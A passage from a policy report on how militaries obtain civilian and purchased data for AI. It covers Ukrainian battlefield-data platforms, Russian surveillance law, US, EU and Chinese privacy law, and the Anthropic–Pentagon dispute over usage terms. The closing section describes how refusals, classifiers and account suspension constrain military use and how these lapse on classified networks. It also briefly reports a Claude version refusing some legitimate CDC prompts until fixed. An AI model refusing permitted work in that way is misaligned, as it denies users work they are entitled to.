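ePPO users send reports because they know the military will receive them, so their consent is clearer than in any other route described so far. Weather app users, by contrast, rarely know that a broker may sell their location to a defence contractor.

Users may know less about the risks. Under the law of war, civilians lose their protection from attack while they directly participate in hostilities. Small Wars Journal warns that reporting targets through ePPO could count as direct participation in some circumstances.

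The danger is more immediate in territory that Russia occupies. Dovidka.info, a Ukrainian advice site, tells people not to activate a reporting bot if Russian forces could get hold of their phone. It advises those who still want to report to use a second phone and a separate Telegram account. Blocking the bot afterwards does not hide it, because Telegram keeps a list of the bots a user has blocked.

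People who use ePPO consent to report a single drone, but their reports also form a dataset that the military can study long after an attack. Biometric Update's *Ukrainian digital ID app enables citizens to report Russian troops* reports that Fedorov answered privacy concerns about Diia by saying that it keeps data in separate registries and that developers were working on a way to notify users of requests for their data.

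The Center for Civil Liberties, a Ukrainian human rights group, reports in *Protecting personal data, information, and communication privacy* that parliament is increasingly considering bills that would give security agencies direct, automated access to state and private databases without requiring legitimate grounds. It also notes that an archive reportedly connected to Diia's databases appeared online in September 2025.

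### Training AI on footage from the front

The data that Ukraine offers to allies and companies comes mostly from military drones, not from citizens' phones. Ukrainian forces share their picture of the battlefield through software called DELTA, which volunteers began developing in 2016. According to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, staff in eight cities along the front combine information from drones, satellites, fixed cameras, sensors and reconnaissance units.

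DELTA supplies most of the 5 million labelled frames in Avengers Labs, the Ukrainian defence ministry's platform for training drone AI, compared with 3,316 in the French and Norwegian test set. The ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* reports that a system trained on the Avengers frames detects 70% of enemy targets in real time and processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. It does not give a false alarm rate. Some models trained on the data steer a drone during the last stage of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target. Others let a drone search an area, find a target by itself and "act in accordance with the mission logic".

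A government resolution of 12 March 2026 sets the conditions for access. The law firm Asters' *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector* explains that a company must show it has no links to Russia and is not under sanctions. It then signs an agreement covering confidentiality, how long and where it may use the platform, and how the ministry will monitor compliance. The company trains its model on the ministry's platform and may not copy or extract the footage. Exporting the resulting military products requires a permit from Ukraine's export control service.

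Fedorov presented this as an exchange in which partners get real combat data and Ukraine gets better autonomous weapons sooner, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*. The Ukrainian technology outlet Компьютерное Обозрение reported in *Велика Британія першою серед партнерів долучається до Avengers Labs* that by September 2026 more than 30 Ukrainian companies were training models on the platform and three of the resulting products were in use at the front.

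Britain became the first foreign government to join. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* on 24 August 2026. It commits both countries to respect each other's control of data and to maintain safeguards on exports and intellectual property, but is not legally binding. The enforceable limits are therefore in the Ukrainian resolution and each company's access agreement.

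A month later the British defence ministry invited proposals and planned to choose up to 12 companies. Ukraine anonymises the footage and delays its release to avoid endangering troops who are still fighting, according to *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026). These safeguards and the ban on copying protect Ukrainian soldiers and the Ukrainian ministry's control of its footage, but the published terms give no rights to the people the drones filmed.

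British plans already go beyond drones. One pilot project uses Ukrainian data and British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor, which will help protect a defence site from spies and "protestors". The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* suggests that airports, prisons and railways could use it too. Data from a war would then help to monitor civilians in Britain, whereas this report mostly follows data that moves from civilians to militaries. Britain is also considering using the Avengers data to identify targets, according to a defence source cited in Rozouvan (2026), *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*.

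Ukraine runs a second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, with software from Palantir, the American company behind Maven. More than 100 Ukrainian companies had access by June 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine opens AI dataroom with real battlefield data for defense companies*. They can use ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets. The platform's stated purpose is to let Ukrainian companies train and test their own models, though the headline of Gosselin-Malo (2026), *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*, could suggest that Palantir is training its own. Public releases do not specify the data rights, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software*, so it is unclear what Palantir may do with the data.

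### Russia

Under a system called SORM, Russian phone and internet companies must install equipment that connects their networks directly to the Federal Security Service (FSB), the main domestic security agency. An officer needs a court order to intercept someone's calls but does not have to show it to the company. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia's system violated the right to privacy, partly because direct access made it easy for officers to intercept calls without a court order. Russia has not been a party to the European Convention on Human Rights since 2022.

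The Yarovaya laws, passed in 2016, also require phone companies to keep the content of calls and messages for up to six months, and records of who contacted whom for three years. Messaging services must help the FSB decrypt messages.

These laws are good evidence of what the FSB can obtain, but weaker evidence about the army, which is a separate institution. The claim that the FSB passes stored calls to military targeting staff is an inference, and the claim that anyone trains military AI on them is a further inference.

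Russia's draft register is a better-documented case of civilian records reaching the military. A law of April 2023 created a single electronic register of people liable for military service. The authorities fill it from civilian databases, including tax, health and education records. A summons legally counts as delivered seven days after it appears in the register, even if the recipient has not read it. The state can then stop the person from leaving the country. If they do not report within 20 days, it can also stop them from driving, taking out loans or registering property. Officials began testing the register in three regions in 2024.

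Most of these records are government files, so this report does not count them as consumer data. The register also does not need AI, since matching names and identity numbers across databases is enough.

Ukraine has also digitised military service. *Apps at War*, by Arnold, Roller and Zhyvogliad, examines Army+ and Reserve+, two apps that the state uses for mobilisation and military administration. Unlike drone reporting, which is voluntary, registration is compulsory for Ukrainians liable for service.

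The evidence about Russian military AI comes largely from captured weapons. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for targets autonomously using a small computer with an Nvidia processor. The agency's engineers had the hardware, which makes the claim stronger than an anonymous allegation, but they were describing an enemy's weapon. Identifying the processor doesn't show which images the drone's model was trained on. Russian developers could have used their own drone footage, as Ukrainian developers did, or public photos. The idea that they used Russian companies' customer data remains an assumption.

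### France and Britain

In January 2026 the French defence ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, a French company that publishes open-weight models and runs a consumer chatbot. The agreement lets the armed forces and several public research bodies use Mistral's models, software and services. The ministry said the systems would run on French-controlled infrastructure so that it kept control of its data. A framework agreement sets general terms for later orders, so it does not show which units use the models or for what. The ministry's assurance about its own data also leaves open whether Mistral trained its models on consumers' chats or other personal text.

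Britain relies more on American companies. On 18 September 2025 its defence secretary signed a partnership with Palantir to develop AI tools for military planning, decision-making and targeting, some of which Ukraine had already tested. Palantir would invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain and create up to 350 jobs, according to the UK government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*.

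The same month, the ministry announced a £400 million contract with Google Cloud for secure cloud services hosted in Britain, though Google remains subject to American law. Like the Pentagon's cloud contracts, this one is for computing capacity. Nothing published about the British agreements shows Google or Palantir giving the military records of their other customers.

### How the states compare

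| State | Consent | Compulsion | Suppliers | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Users choose to report to the military; people in drone footage do not | Military registration | Ukrainian companies and the state; also Telegram and Palantir | Rules for Avengers Labs are public; data rights for Brave1 Dataroom are not |
| Russia | Neither SORM nor the draft register requires it | Direct FSB access to networks; draft register | Mainly Russian phone and internet companies | Laws are public; military use of the data is mostly secret |
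| France | The Mistral agreement does not address people whose text trained the models | Not part of the agreement | A French company | A general announcement |
| Britain | People in Ukrainian drone footage have no say | Not part of the agreements | Mainly American companies; British startups use Ukrainian data | Press releases and a non-binding declaration |

The table compares particular programmes, not everything these states do. France and Britain also have laws that compel companies to hand over communications data.

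Using a domestic AI supplier mainly protects the state. With Mistral as a supplier, France is less exposed than Britain to a foreign company withdrawing its service or a foreign court demanding its data. But people whose writing helped train Mistral's models gain no additional control because the company is French. A state's own consent arrangements also do little for foreigners. Ukraine, for example, used Clearview AI to identify Russian soldiers, who had not consented.

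Disclosure does not necessarily mean restraint. Russia publishes the rules of its draft register partly because penalties work better when people know about them. Britain and France impose far less on their citizens through their agreements with suppliers, but they have published less about what those suppliers may do with the data.

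## Privacy and intelligence law as a limit on a state's own military

France and Britain can compel phone companies to hand over records, but a military that buys the same information from a broker may not need that power. For example, a weather app could collect a year of location data from 100,000 phones, and its developer could sell the data to a broker. The broker could then offer it to the defence ministry of the country where the phones' owners live. Analysts could search the data with a language model, and the army could later use a similar dataset in operations abroad. American, European and Chinese law would each interrupt this process at a different step.

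### Collection and sale in the United States

No general federal privacy law covers the weather app. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a developer that deceives its users, and about twenty states have their own privacy laws, but in much of the country a vaguely worded notice is enough to meet the legal requirements.

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 comes closest to covering the sale of consumer data to the government. It bars phone and internet companies from giving customers' records to the government without legal process. Data brokers barely existed in 1986, and Congress did not include them in the law. According to the Brennan Center (2026), a company that may not sell records to the government can therefore sell them to a broker, which can resell them to the government.

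### What the Supreme Court has decided

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. Police looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant, which a judge issues only if there is good reason to expect the search to find it. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for information they give to a company, such as the phone numbers they dial. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine.

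In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to phone location records. Police investigating a series of robberies had ordered a phone company to hand over seven days of a suspect's records without a warrant. The records came from phone masts and located him about 101 times a day, each time to within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. The Court held that obtaining them was a search, because a phone follows its owner into homes and doctors' offices and people need one to take part in modern life.

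In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court extended this protection to much shorter periods. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police got a warrant for Google's records of phones within 150 metres of the building. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 users, then more detail on nine of them, then the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. Google's records located a phone to within about 20 metres every two minutes.

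The government argued that two hours of data revealed too little to count as a search. The majority disagreed because police could choose any two hours from a complete archive. It also rejected the argument that Chatrie had volunteered the data by switching on Google's location feature. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito argued that the period was too short and that users had shared the data with Google.

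Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, rank the 6–3 Chatrie decision among the most important Fourth Amendment rulings of the century. But in both cases police compelled the company to hand over the data, so neither ruling settles whether the Pentagon needs a warrant to buy our file.

### Is buying a search?

US government agencies do not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy or use commercial data for intelligence purposes, according to *End-Running Warrants*, a law review article. A 1985 Supreme Court decision gives this view some support. The Court held that a detective who bought magazines in a bookshop had neither searched the shop nor seized anything, since he did what any customer could do.

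Rahbar's *Laundering Data* (2022) argues that buying location data nonetheless violates *Carpenter*. One weakness of the bookshop comparison is that the shop sold its own magazines, while a broker sells a record of someone else's movements, usually without that person's knowledge.

*Chatrie* makes the government's position harder to defend but does not defeat it. The majority rejected the idea that people freely share their location by using ordinary phone services, so the government can no longer rely on the user's supposed choice to share the data, though it can still rely on the seller's choice to sell it. The opinion's wording supports both sides. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in one place that police intrude on privacy when they "demand" location records, which does not describe a purchase, and in another that they conduct a search when they "acquire" them, which does.

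Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for a different reason. He treats location data as the user's own property, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). On that theory, a court could ask whether the broker had any right to sell the data, which would be a more serious problem for the Pentagon than a dispute about whether the government compelled disclosure.

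Even if a court decided that buying the file was a search, a defence agency could argue that the search was reasonable without a warrant. The usual warrant requirement applies to police looking for evidence of a crime, and the agency would say it was gathering intelligence.

Such a case may take a long time to reach court. Chatrie could challenge the search because prosecutors used the data against him, whereas someone whose phone is in a military file will rarely find out. Until a court rules, officials' access to the data depends on whether they have the budget to buy it rather than on whether they have good reason for a warrant, according to Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale*.

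### The intelligence agencies' own rules

Without a warrant requirement, the main limits on the Pentagon are rules that the executive branch wrote for itself. Executive Order 12333 authorises defence agencies to collect foreign intelligence without going to court. An agency may collect information about Americans only if it reasonably believes that its mission requires the information and the information falls into a permitted category. One category is publicly available information, which the intelligence agencies define to include anything the public can buy, so our file qualifies.

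ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) adds stricter rules for "sensitive" purchases. It also closes a gap in the definition that ODNI's advisers used in 2022, which left out data that companies sell only to governments. A purchase is now sensitive if the agency expects the data to contain either of the following:

- a "substantial volume" of information that identifies Americans
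- more than a "de minimis" (trivial) volume of especially private data, such as medical records, or of data that reveals someone's pattern of life

The framework gives no number for either threshold. Our file is clearly sensitive anyway, because it holds a year of trails from 100,000 Americans. The missing numbers matter more for a worldwide file of the kind the Defense Intelligence Agency bought. If such a file covered 10 million phones and only 1% belonged to Americans, it would still include 100,000 Americans. Just Security criticises the framework for letting each agency decide such cases and for not listing location tracking as sensitive.

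Before an agency buys a sensitive file, its lawyers must confirm that it has the authority, and its staff must assess the privacy risks and try to find out where the data came from. The agency head or a delegated senior official then decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The agency also chooses its own extra safeguards, such as requiring a senior official to approve searches for information about Americans, and no judge is involved in any of these steps.

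There are exceptions for emergencies, free samples, and research and development. To use the research exception, an agency must notify ODNI, have a review board oversee the work, and use the data only for that research. An experiment in training a model on Americans' location trails could plausibly qualify. A British review suggests agencies would find such data useful. It found that the best training data for intelligence services tends to be publicly available and "sometimes commercially curated", and it expected the use of such data for training to grow.

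The U.S. Space Force's *Headquarters Space Force Guidance Memorandum on Proper Use of Commercially Available Information* (2026) turns the framework into a five-level scale. Our file would be at the top, "extremely sensitive", because it persistently tracks people inside the United States. Only named staff could open it, and they would need approval before each search. A file that covered only foreigners in another country would be at the bottom. Lawyers and privacy staff would still review it before purchase, and the unit would have to catalogue it, but searches would not need approval.

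The Space Force gave its units nine months from 7 May 2026 to adopt these rules. The Space Force also treats any file without Americans' information as not sensitive "by definition", but ODNI's framework protects the pattern of life of anyone in the United States. A file on foreign students in Ohio would therefore be sensitive under ODNI's framework but not under the Space Force document.

The framework covers intelligence agencies and the intelligence branches of the armed services. Special Operations Command, which bought Locate X, is not on the list of recipients. In May 2026, the Space Force expected the Pentagon to issue wider guidance on commercial data.

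The rules for the AI that analysts would use to search purchased data have become less specific. On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security. The new memorandum requires agencies to use AI consistently with the Constitution and privacy law but does not explain how. A framework of safeguards was due in September. Unless it sets its own limits on purchased data, requiring agencies to obey existing law adds little protection, because the government already considers these purchases lawful.

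ODNI published its first report on intelligence agencies' commercial data in September 2026, with figures on sensitive purchases and some of the spending, according to *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman, 2026). Congress and the public can use these figures to argue for limits, but publishing them does not stop agencies from buying data.

### What Congress could change

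The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would bar federal agencies, including the Pentagon, from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House passed it in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. The House version protected people in the United States and Americans abroad, so the army could still buy data about foreigners abroad.

The Government Surveillance Reform Act goes further by combining limits on buying Americans' data with a warrant requirement for searching communications that agencies have collected under Section 702, the foreign surveillance law. The bill was pending in July 2026. It will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first, though its sponsors can reintroduce it.

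Section 702 expired in June 2026 after attempts at a temporary extension failed (Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026)). CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported disagreement over what a lapse would mean. A transition rule allows surveillance to continue under existing orders until they run out.

In November, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, two senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, were pressing to renew the surveillance law before the new Congress began (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, described a plan to attach the extension to the annual defence bill, and expected the incoming Democratic majority to reform the law if given the chance.

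Renewing Section 702 or letting it lapse would not affect our file, because the broker sells it voluntarily. A lapse could make buying data more attractive to agencies, because they would lose one way to compel companies to hand it over.

### The European Union

European law is much stricter with the weather app and the broker. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for collecting location data, which for advertising usually means the user's consent. Under its purpose limitation rule, a company may not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the one it gave when collecting it. If a user agreed to local forecasts and advertising, a sale to the army would normally need either new consent or a specific law allowing it. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

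The GDPR does not bind an intelligence service or defence ministry that buys data to protect national security, because the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state and the GDPR does not cover activities outside the scope of EU law. It still binds the seller. In *Privacy International* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law applies when a state orders phone companies to pass data to its intelligence services, even for national security, because the companies are processing the data. The court added that EU law does not govern measures a state carries out directly, without imposing duties on the companies.

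A European broker that sold our file without a legal basis would therefore break the law, but the data protection authority would have no power under the GDPR over the ministry that received the file. National law and the European Convention on Human Rights would still apply to the ministry.

National law often does little to regulate the commercial data that intelligence agencies buy. *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), a study by the European policy institute Interface, compared intelligence laws in the Netherlands, Britain, the United States and Germany. None had a coherent set of rules for commercial data from purchase to deletion. The study also surveyed intelligence overseers from 11 democracies. All but one delegation said they were not told about new contracts, and none had the power to block one.

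In Norway, which is outside the EU but applies the GDPR, the oversight committee concluded that the military intelligence service was acting unlawfully by buying metadata (records of communications rather than their content) without a clear legal basis. The defence ministry responded by applying its procedures for openly available information, so Norwegian officials, like those in the United States, dealt with the problem partly by treating purchased data as if it were public.

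The EU's AI Act does not restrict the analysis either, because it excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For example, its ban on building face recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping would not bind an army that built one only for its own use. The Act still covers civilian uses, so a company that sells the same software to an army and to shops must follow the Act when selling to shops.

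European law therefore protects people mainly by making the file illegal to sell, but enforcement is weak. Interface cites reporting that at least three Hungarian intelligence services have used Webloc, a tool that tracks phones through advertising data, since 2022. The free sample that journalists received from an American broker also included phones in Germany, where the GDPR had applied for years.

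### China

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, regulates companies much as the GDPR does. It treats location trails as sensitive, so the weather app needs the user's separate consent to collect them, and again to pass them to another firm. Selling them illegally can be a crime, and under a 2017 interpretation by China's highest court and prosecutors, 50 location records can be enough for a conviction. A phone that recorded its position every two minutes, as Google's service did, would produce that many in 100 minutes.

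A Chinese military unit would not need a broker's file if it could get the data from the company that holds it. China's privacy law requires state bodies to stay within their legal powers and take no more data than their duties require, but they do not need consent when carrying out their legal duties. They also need not notify people if another law requires secrecy or if notifying them would obstruct the work. The intelligence law requires such secrecy, so people whose records intelligence officers took would probably never know.

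China's personal information law has no separate chapter on the People's Liberation Army. A related law, the Data Security Law, leaves rules for protecting military data to the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces. When a state body breaks the personal information law, its superiors order it to correct the problem and can discipline the officials responsible. A company that breaks the same law can be fined up to 5% of its annual turnover.

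Chinese consumers may therefore be better protected than many Americans against data brokers but less protected against their own government. A PLA unit that exceeded its powers would be breaking the law, but nobody outside the state could easily make it stop.

| Step | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection by the app | Often legal with a notice | Usually needs consent | Needs separate consent |
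| Sale to a broker | Legal in most states | Needs a legal basis | Needs separate consent; illegal sale can be a crime |
| Purchase by a defence agency | Internal approval; no warrant, in the government's view | National law, often unclear; the seller may break the GDPR | Allowed for legal duties; the agency may not need to buy |
| Analysis with AI | Internal rules, strictest for data about Americans | National law; the AI Act does not apply | Only as far as legal duties require |
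| Use abroad | Very few privacy limits | National law and, in some cases, human rights law | Few practical limits |

### Reducing what there is to take

At least on paper, all three legal systems control weather apps and data brokers more tightly than the army. A further question is how much could be done before the army obtains the data.

The most effective measure is not to keep the data. In July 2025 Google moved its users' location histories from its own servers to their phones. It told the Supreme Court that it could therefore no longer answer warrants like the one in *Chatrie*. The change works whether the state requests the data, offers to buy it or legally compels its disclosure, and no court has to enforce it. It also deprives police of evidence. American police sent Google more than 11,000 such warrants in 2020 alone, some of them for serious crimes. The change does not affect location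 records that other apps, such as weather apps, send elsewhere.

Maryland prohibits the sale of sensitive data, including precise location data, and Oregon bans the sale of location data accurate to within 1,750 feet. Montana instead restricts purchases by its own state and local agencies. A state can forbid companies to sell data but cannot forbid the Pentagon to buy it, so laws like Maryland's are more useful for limiting the US military.

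The FTC's orders against location brokers limit the military less than they appear to. In 2024 the FTC barred X-Mode, the prayer app's data broker, from selling data about visits to sensitive places such as clinics and places of worship. X-Mode also had to delete the location data it had collected, and any products made from it, unless users consented or the data no longer identified anyone. But the order does not cover data from outside the United States that federal agencies use for national security.

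A later order against Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel, whose data supplied Locate X, also makes exceptions for national security and law enforcement. An order against a third broker, Mobilewalla, is more useful because it cuts off a source of data, barring the company from collecting data from advertising auctions for any purpose other than bidding in them.

California lets residents delete their data from every registered broker with one request. Since August 2026 brokers have had to collect these requests at least every 45 days and act on them. If enough people asked, this would gradually shrink our file. It would not remove the copy the defence agency bought in July or the weather app's own records, because the law covers only companies that have no direct relationship with the customer.

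Regulators can also order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, whose photo-storage app had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition software. The settlement required the company to delete both the pictures and the models. NBC News had reported in 2019 that Everalbum was offering the software to police forces and the military.

Deleting a whole model avoids the unsolved problem of removing one person's information from it. But a deletion order binds the company that trained the model, not a foreign army or anyone else who has already downloaded it, and the FTC has no authority over the Pentagon. Deletion is also a drastic penalty for a general-purpose model that learned from billions of pages, which may be why regulators have used it mostly on smaller, specialised systems. It is probably most useful as a deterrent, because a developer that could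 lose its whole model has a reason to check where its training data came from.

### Are foreigners protected?

Most of the American measures protect Americans. The *Chatrie* dispute and the reform bills concern how the US government treats people in its own country and its citizens abroad. Irion (2026), in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, objects that everyone else remains a legitimate target for mass surveillance with AI. Executive Order 12333 and, before it lapsed, Section 702 allowed the United States to intercept foreigners' communications abroad. A 2022 order by President Biden gives foreigners some safeguards, but Irion doubts they are worth much under the current administration. The order concerns signals intelligence, so it probably does not cover data bought from a broker.

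Irion is largely right about the rules for buyers. The Space Force scale makes the difference explicit, with American trails at the top and foreign ones at the bottom. Some defenders of the difference would reply that armies exist to watch foreign threats, and that no American judge could sensibly approve every search of a phone in Iran. This is a good argument against requiring warrants abroad, but not against limiting how much data an army buys, how long it keeps the data, or who may search it.

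Some courts have extended privacy limits to the surveillance of foreigners. In 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the country's foreign intelligence service must respect the privacy of foreigners abroad when it monitors their communications. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held that people outside Britain could complain about British interception of their messages. Both cases concerned interception, so it is uncertain how they would apply to data that a state buys, but they show that a state can run a foreign intelligence service while giving foreigners some privacy protection.

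Irion wants binding international rules and suggests that the EU demand the same safeguards for its citizens that Americans receive. Neither seems likely soon, because governments usually exempt national security from their agreements.

Rules for data sellers are a quicker way to protect people abroad. The GDPR protects anyone in the EU, whatever their nationality, and applies to foreign companies that track them there. A phone that does not record its owner's movements protects an Iraqi as well as an American. The FTC can also act against American companies for conduct in the United States that harms people elsewhere. It chose to exclude foreign data used for national security from its order against X-Mode, but it could cover such data in future orders.

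## Company usage terms and the dispute over "any lawful use"

An agency that wants to search a year of purchased location records with AI needs a model, and private companies own the most capable ones. American law leaves the Pentagon mostly free to do this kind of search, so a supplier's terms may be the only limit from outside the government. Anthropic tried to hold the Pentagon to such limits in early 2026. The Pentagon shut the company out of its supply chain, and the case is still in court.

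### How terms bind a military customer

Suppose a company's terms forbid mass surveillance, but an analyst gives its chatbot those records and asks which phones were at a protest. On an ordinary commercial service, the model might refuse because its developer trained it to. A classifier, a smaller program that screens prompts and answers, might block the exchange or alert the company. Staff could then investigate the account and suspend it.

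Most of these checks disappear on a classified network. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's position in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company built a separate line of models, Claude Gov, for national security customers. Software on Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't block anything. Anthropic also can't read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. Lin called Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit".

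Anthropic would therefore learn about the protest search only if someone told it. Contractors such as Palantir would be the most likely to do so, because they ran the platforms and had agreed to the policy, but they would be reporting their own customer. Once told, Anthropic could complain, sue, or decline to supply the next version.

Refusals that developers train into a model work even when nobody is monitoring its use, but they are crude. In 2025, the standard commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Searches of location data are even harder to screen, because the same question can be lawful or unlawful depending on whose phones are in the data and what authority the analyst has.

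Suspension works best when the company runs the servers, as Microsoft did when it cut off some services to an Israeli unit in 2025. OpenAI claims this advantage for its Pentagon contract. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states that OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, with classifiers the company can update and engineers with security clearances working alongside the military. If this is accurate, OpenAI can see more than Anthropic could. But the announcement does not specify how much those engineers can see, or whether they could tell anyone outside the classified system about a breach.

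### How the companies loosened their limits

A company can also rewrite its published policy. Until January 2024 OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" uses. The company then dropped those words but still told customers not to develop or use weapons with its service. By the end of that year it was working with the arms company Anduril on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

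Meta's terms for Llama prohibited military use and espionage. In November 2024, days after Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had adapted Llama, Meta made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. It extended the exception to allied governments the next year. The terms still barred the PLA, but its researchers already had the model weights.

Google let its Project Maven contract lapse after staff protests in 2018, but in February 2025 it deleted its promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Anthropic also loosened its restrictions, and by January 2026 its policy for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets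 without human control.

### The break with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted the company to drop every restriction and permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, that training and testing had not shown Claude to be safe for either prohibited use. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

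On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

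Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain risk designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. It was the first such designation of an American company, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

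Michael wrote the risk assessment behind the designation. He cited Anthropic's refusal and its power to change Claude's safeguards and weights. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. On 4 March, two days after calling the company an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

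### Why purchased data was at the centre

Neither side defended mass surveillance. OpenAI reported that the Pentagon considered it illegal and had no plans for it. The two sides disagreed over what the phrase covers when an agency buys the data. The government regards such purchases as lawful, so a contract for "any lawful use" would let an analyst run the protest search. Amodei told Michael that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

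In an internal memo that the technology site The Information published in March, Amodei wrote that late in the talks the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analysing bulk acquired data. This is one side's account, written just after the talks collapsed.

OpenAI's contract supports the view that purchased data was the gap. OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and the original wording restricted the monitoring of Americans' "private information". SiliconANGLE (2026) explained that this would not have stopped the Pentagon from using personal data bought from brokers. After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause on 2 March that explicitly covers "commercially acquired" data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *OpenAI,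 Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026).

### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). The 2010 law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The 2018 law is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function.

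Lin ruled on the 2010 law on 27 August and sided with Anthropic on nearly everything. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. She found that Hegseth had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticising the administration. She set aside the designation under the 2010 law and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The Pentagon remained free to end its own contracts. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

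On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on a small news site, reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that the law's test is the company's conduct, whatever its motives. Anthropic said it could not switch Claude off remotely. The judges answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

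The judges in Washington had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the majority disagreed with her about Hegseth's motive. Lin found that he was punishing speech, while the majority found that he acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term he considered essential.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. While Lin's order stands, civilian agencies may use Claude, and contractors may use it in unrelated business. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, since it has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United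 States Department of War*.

### The agreements with eight companies

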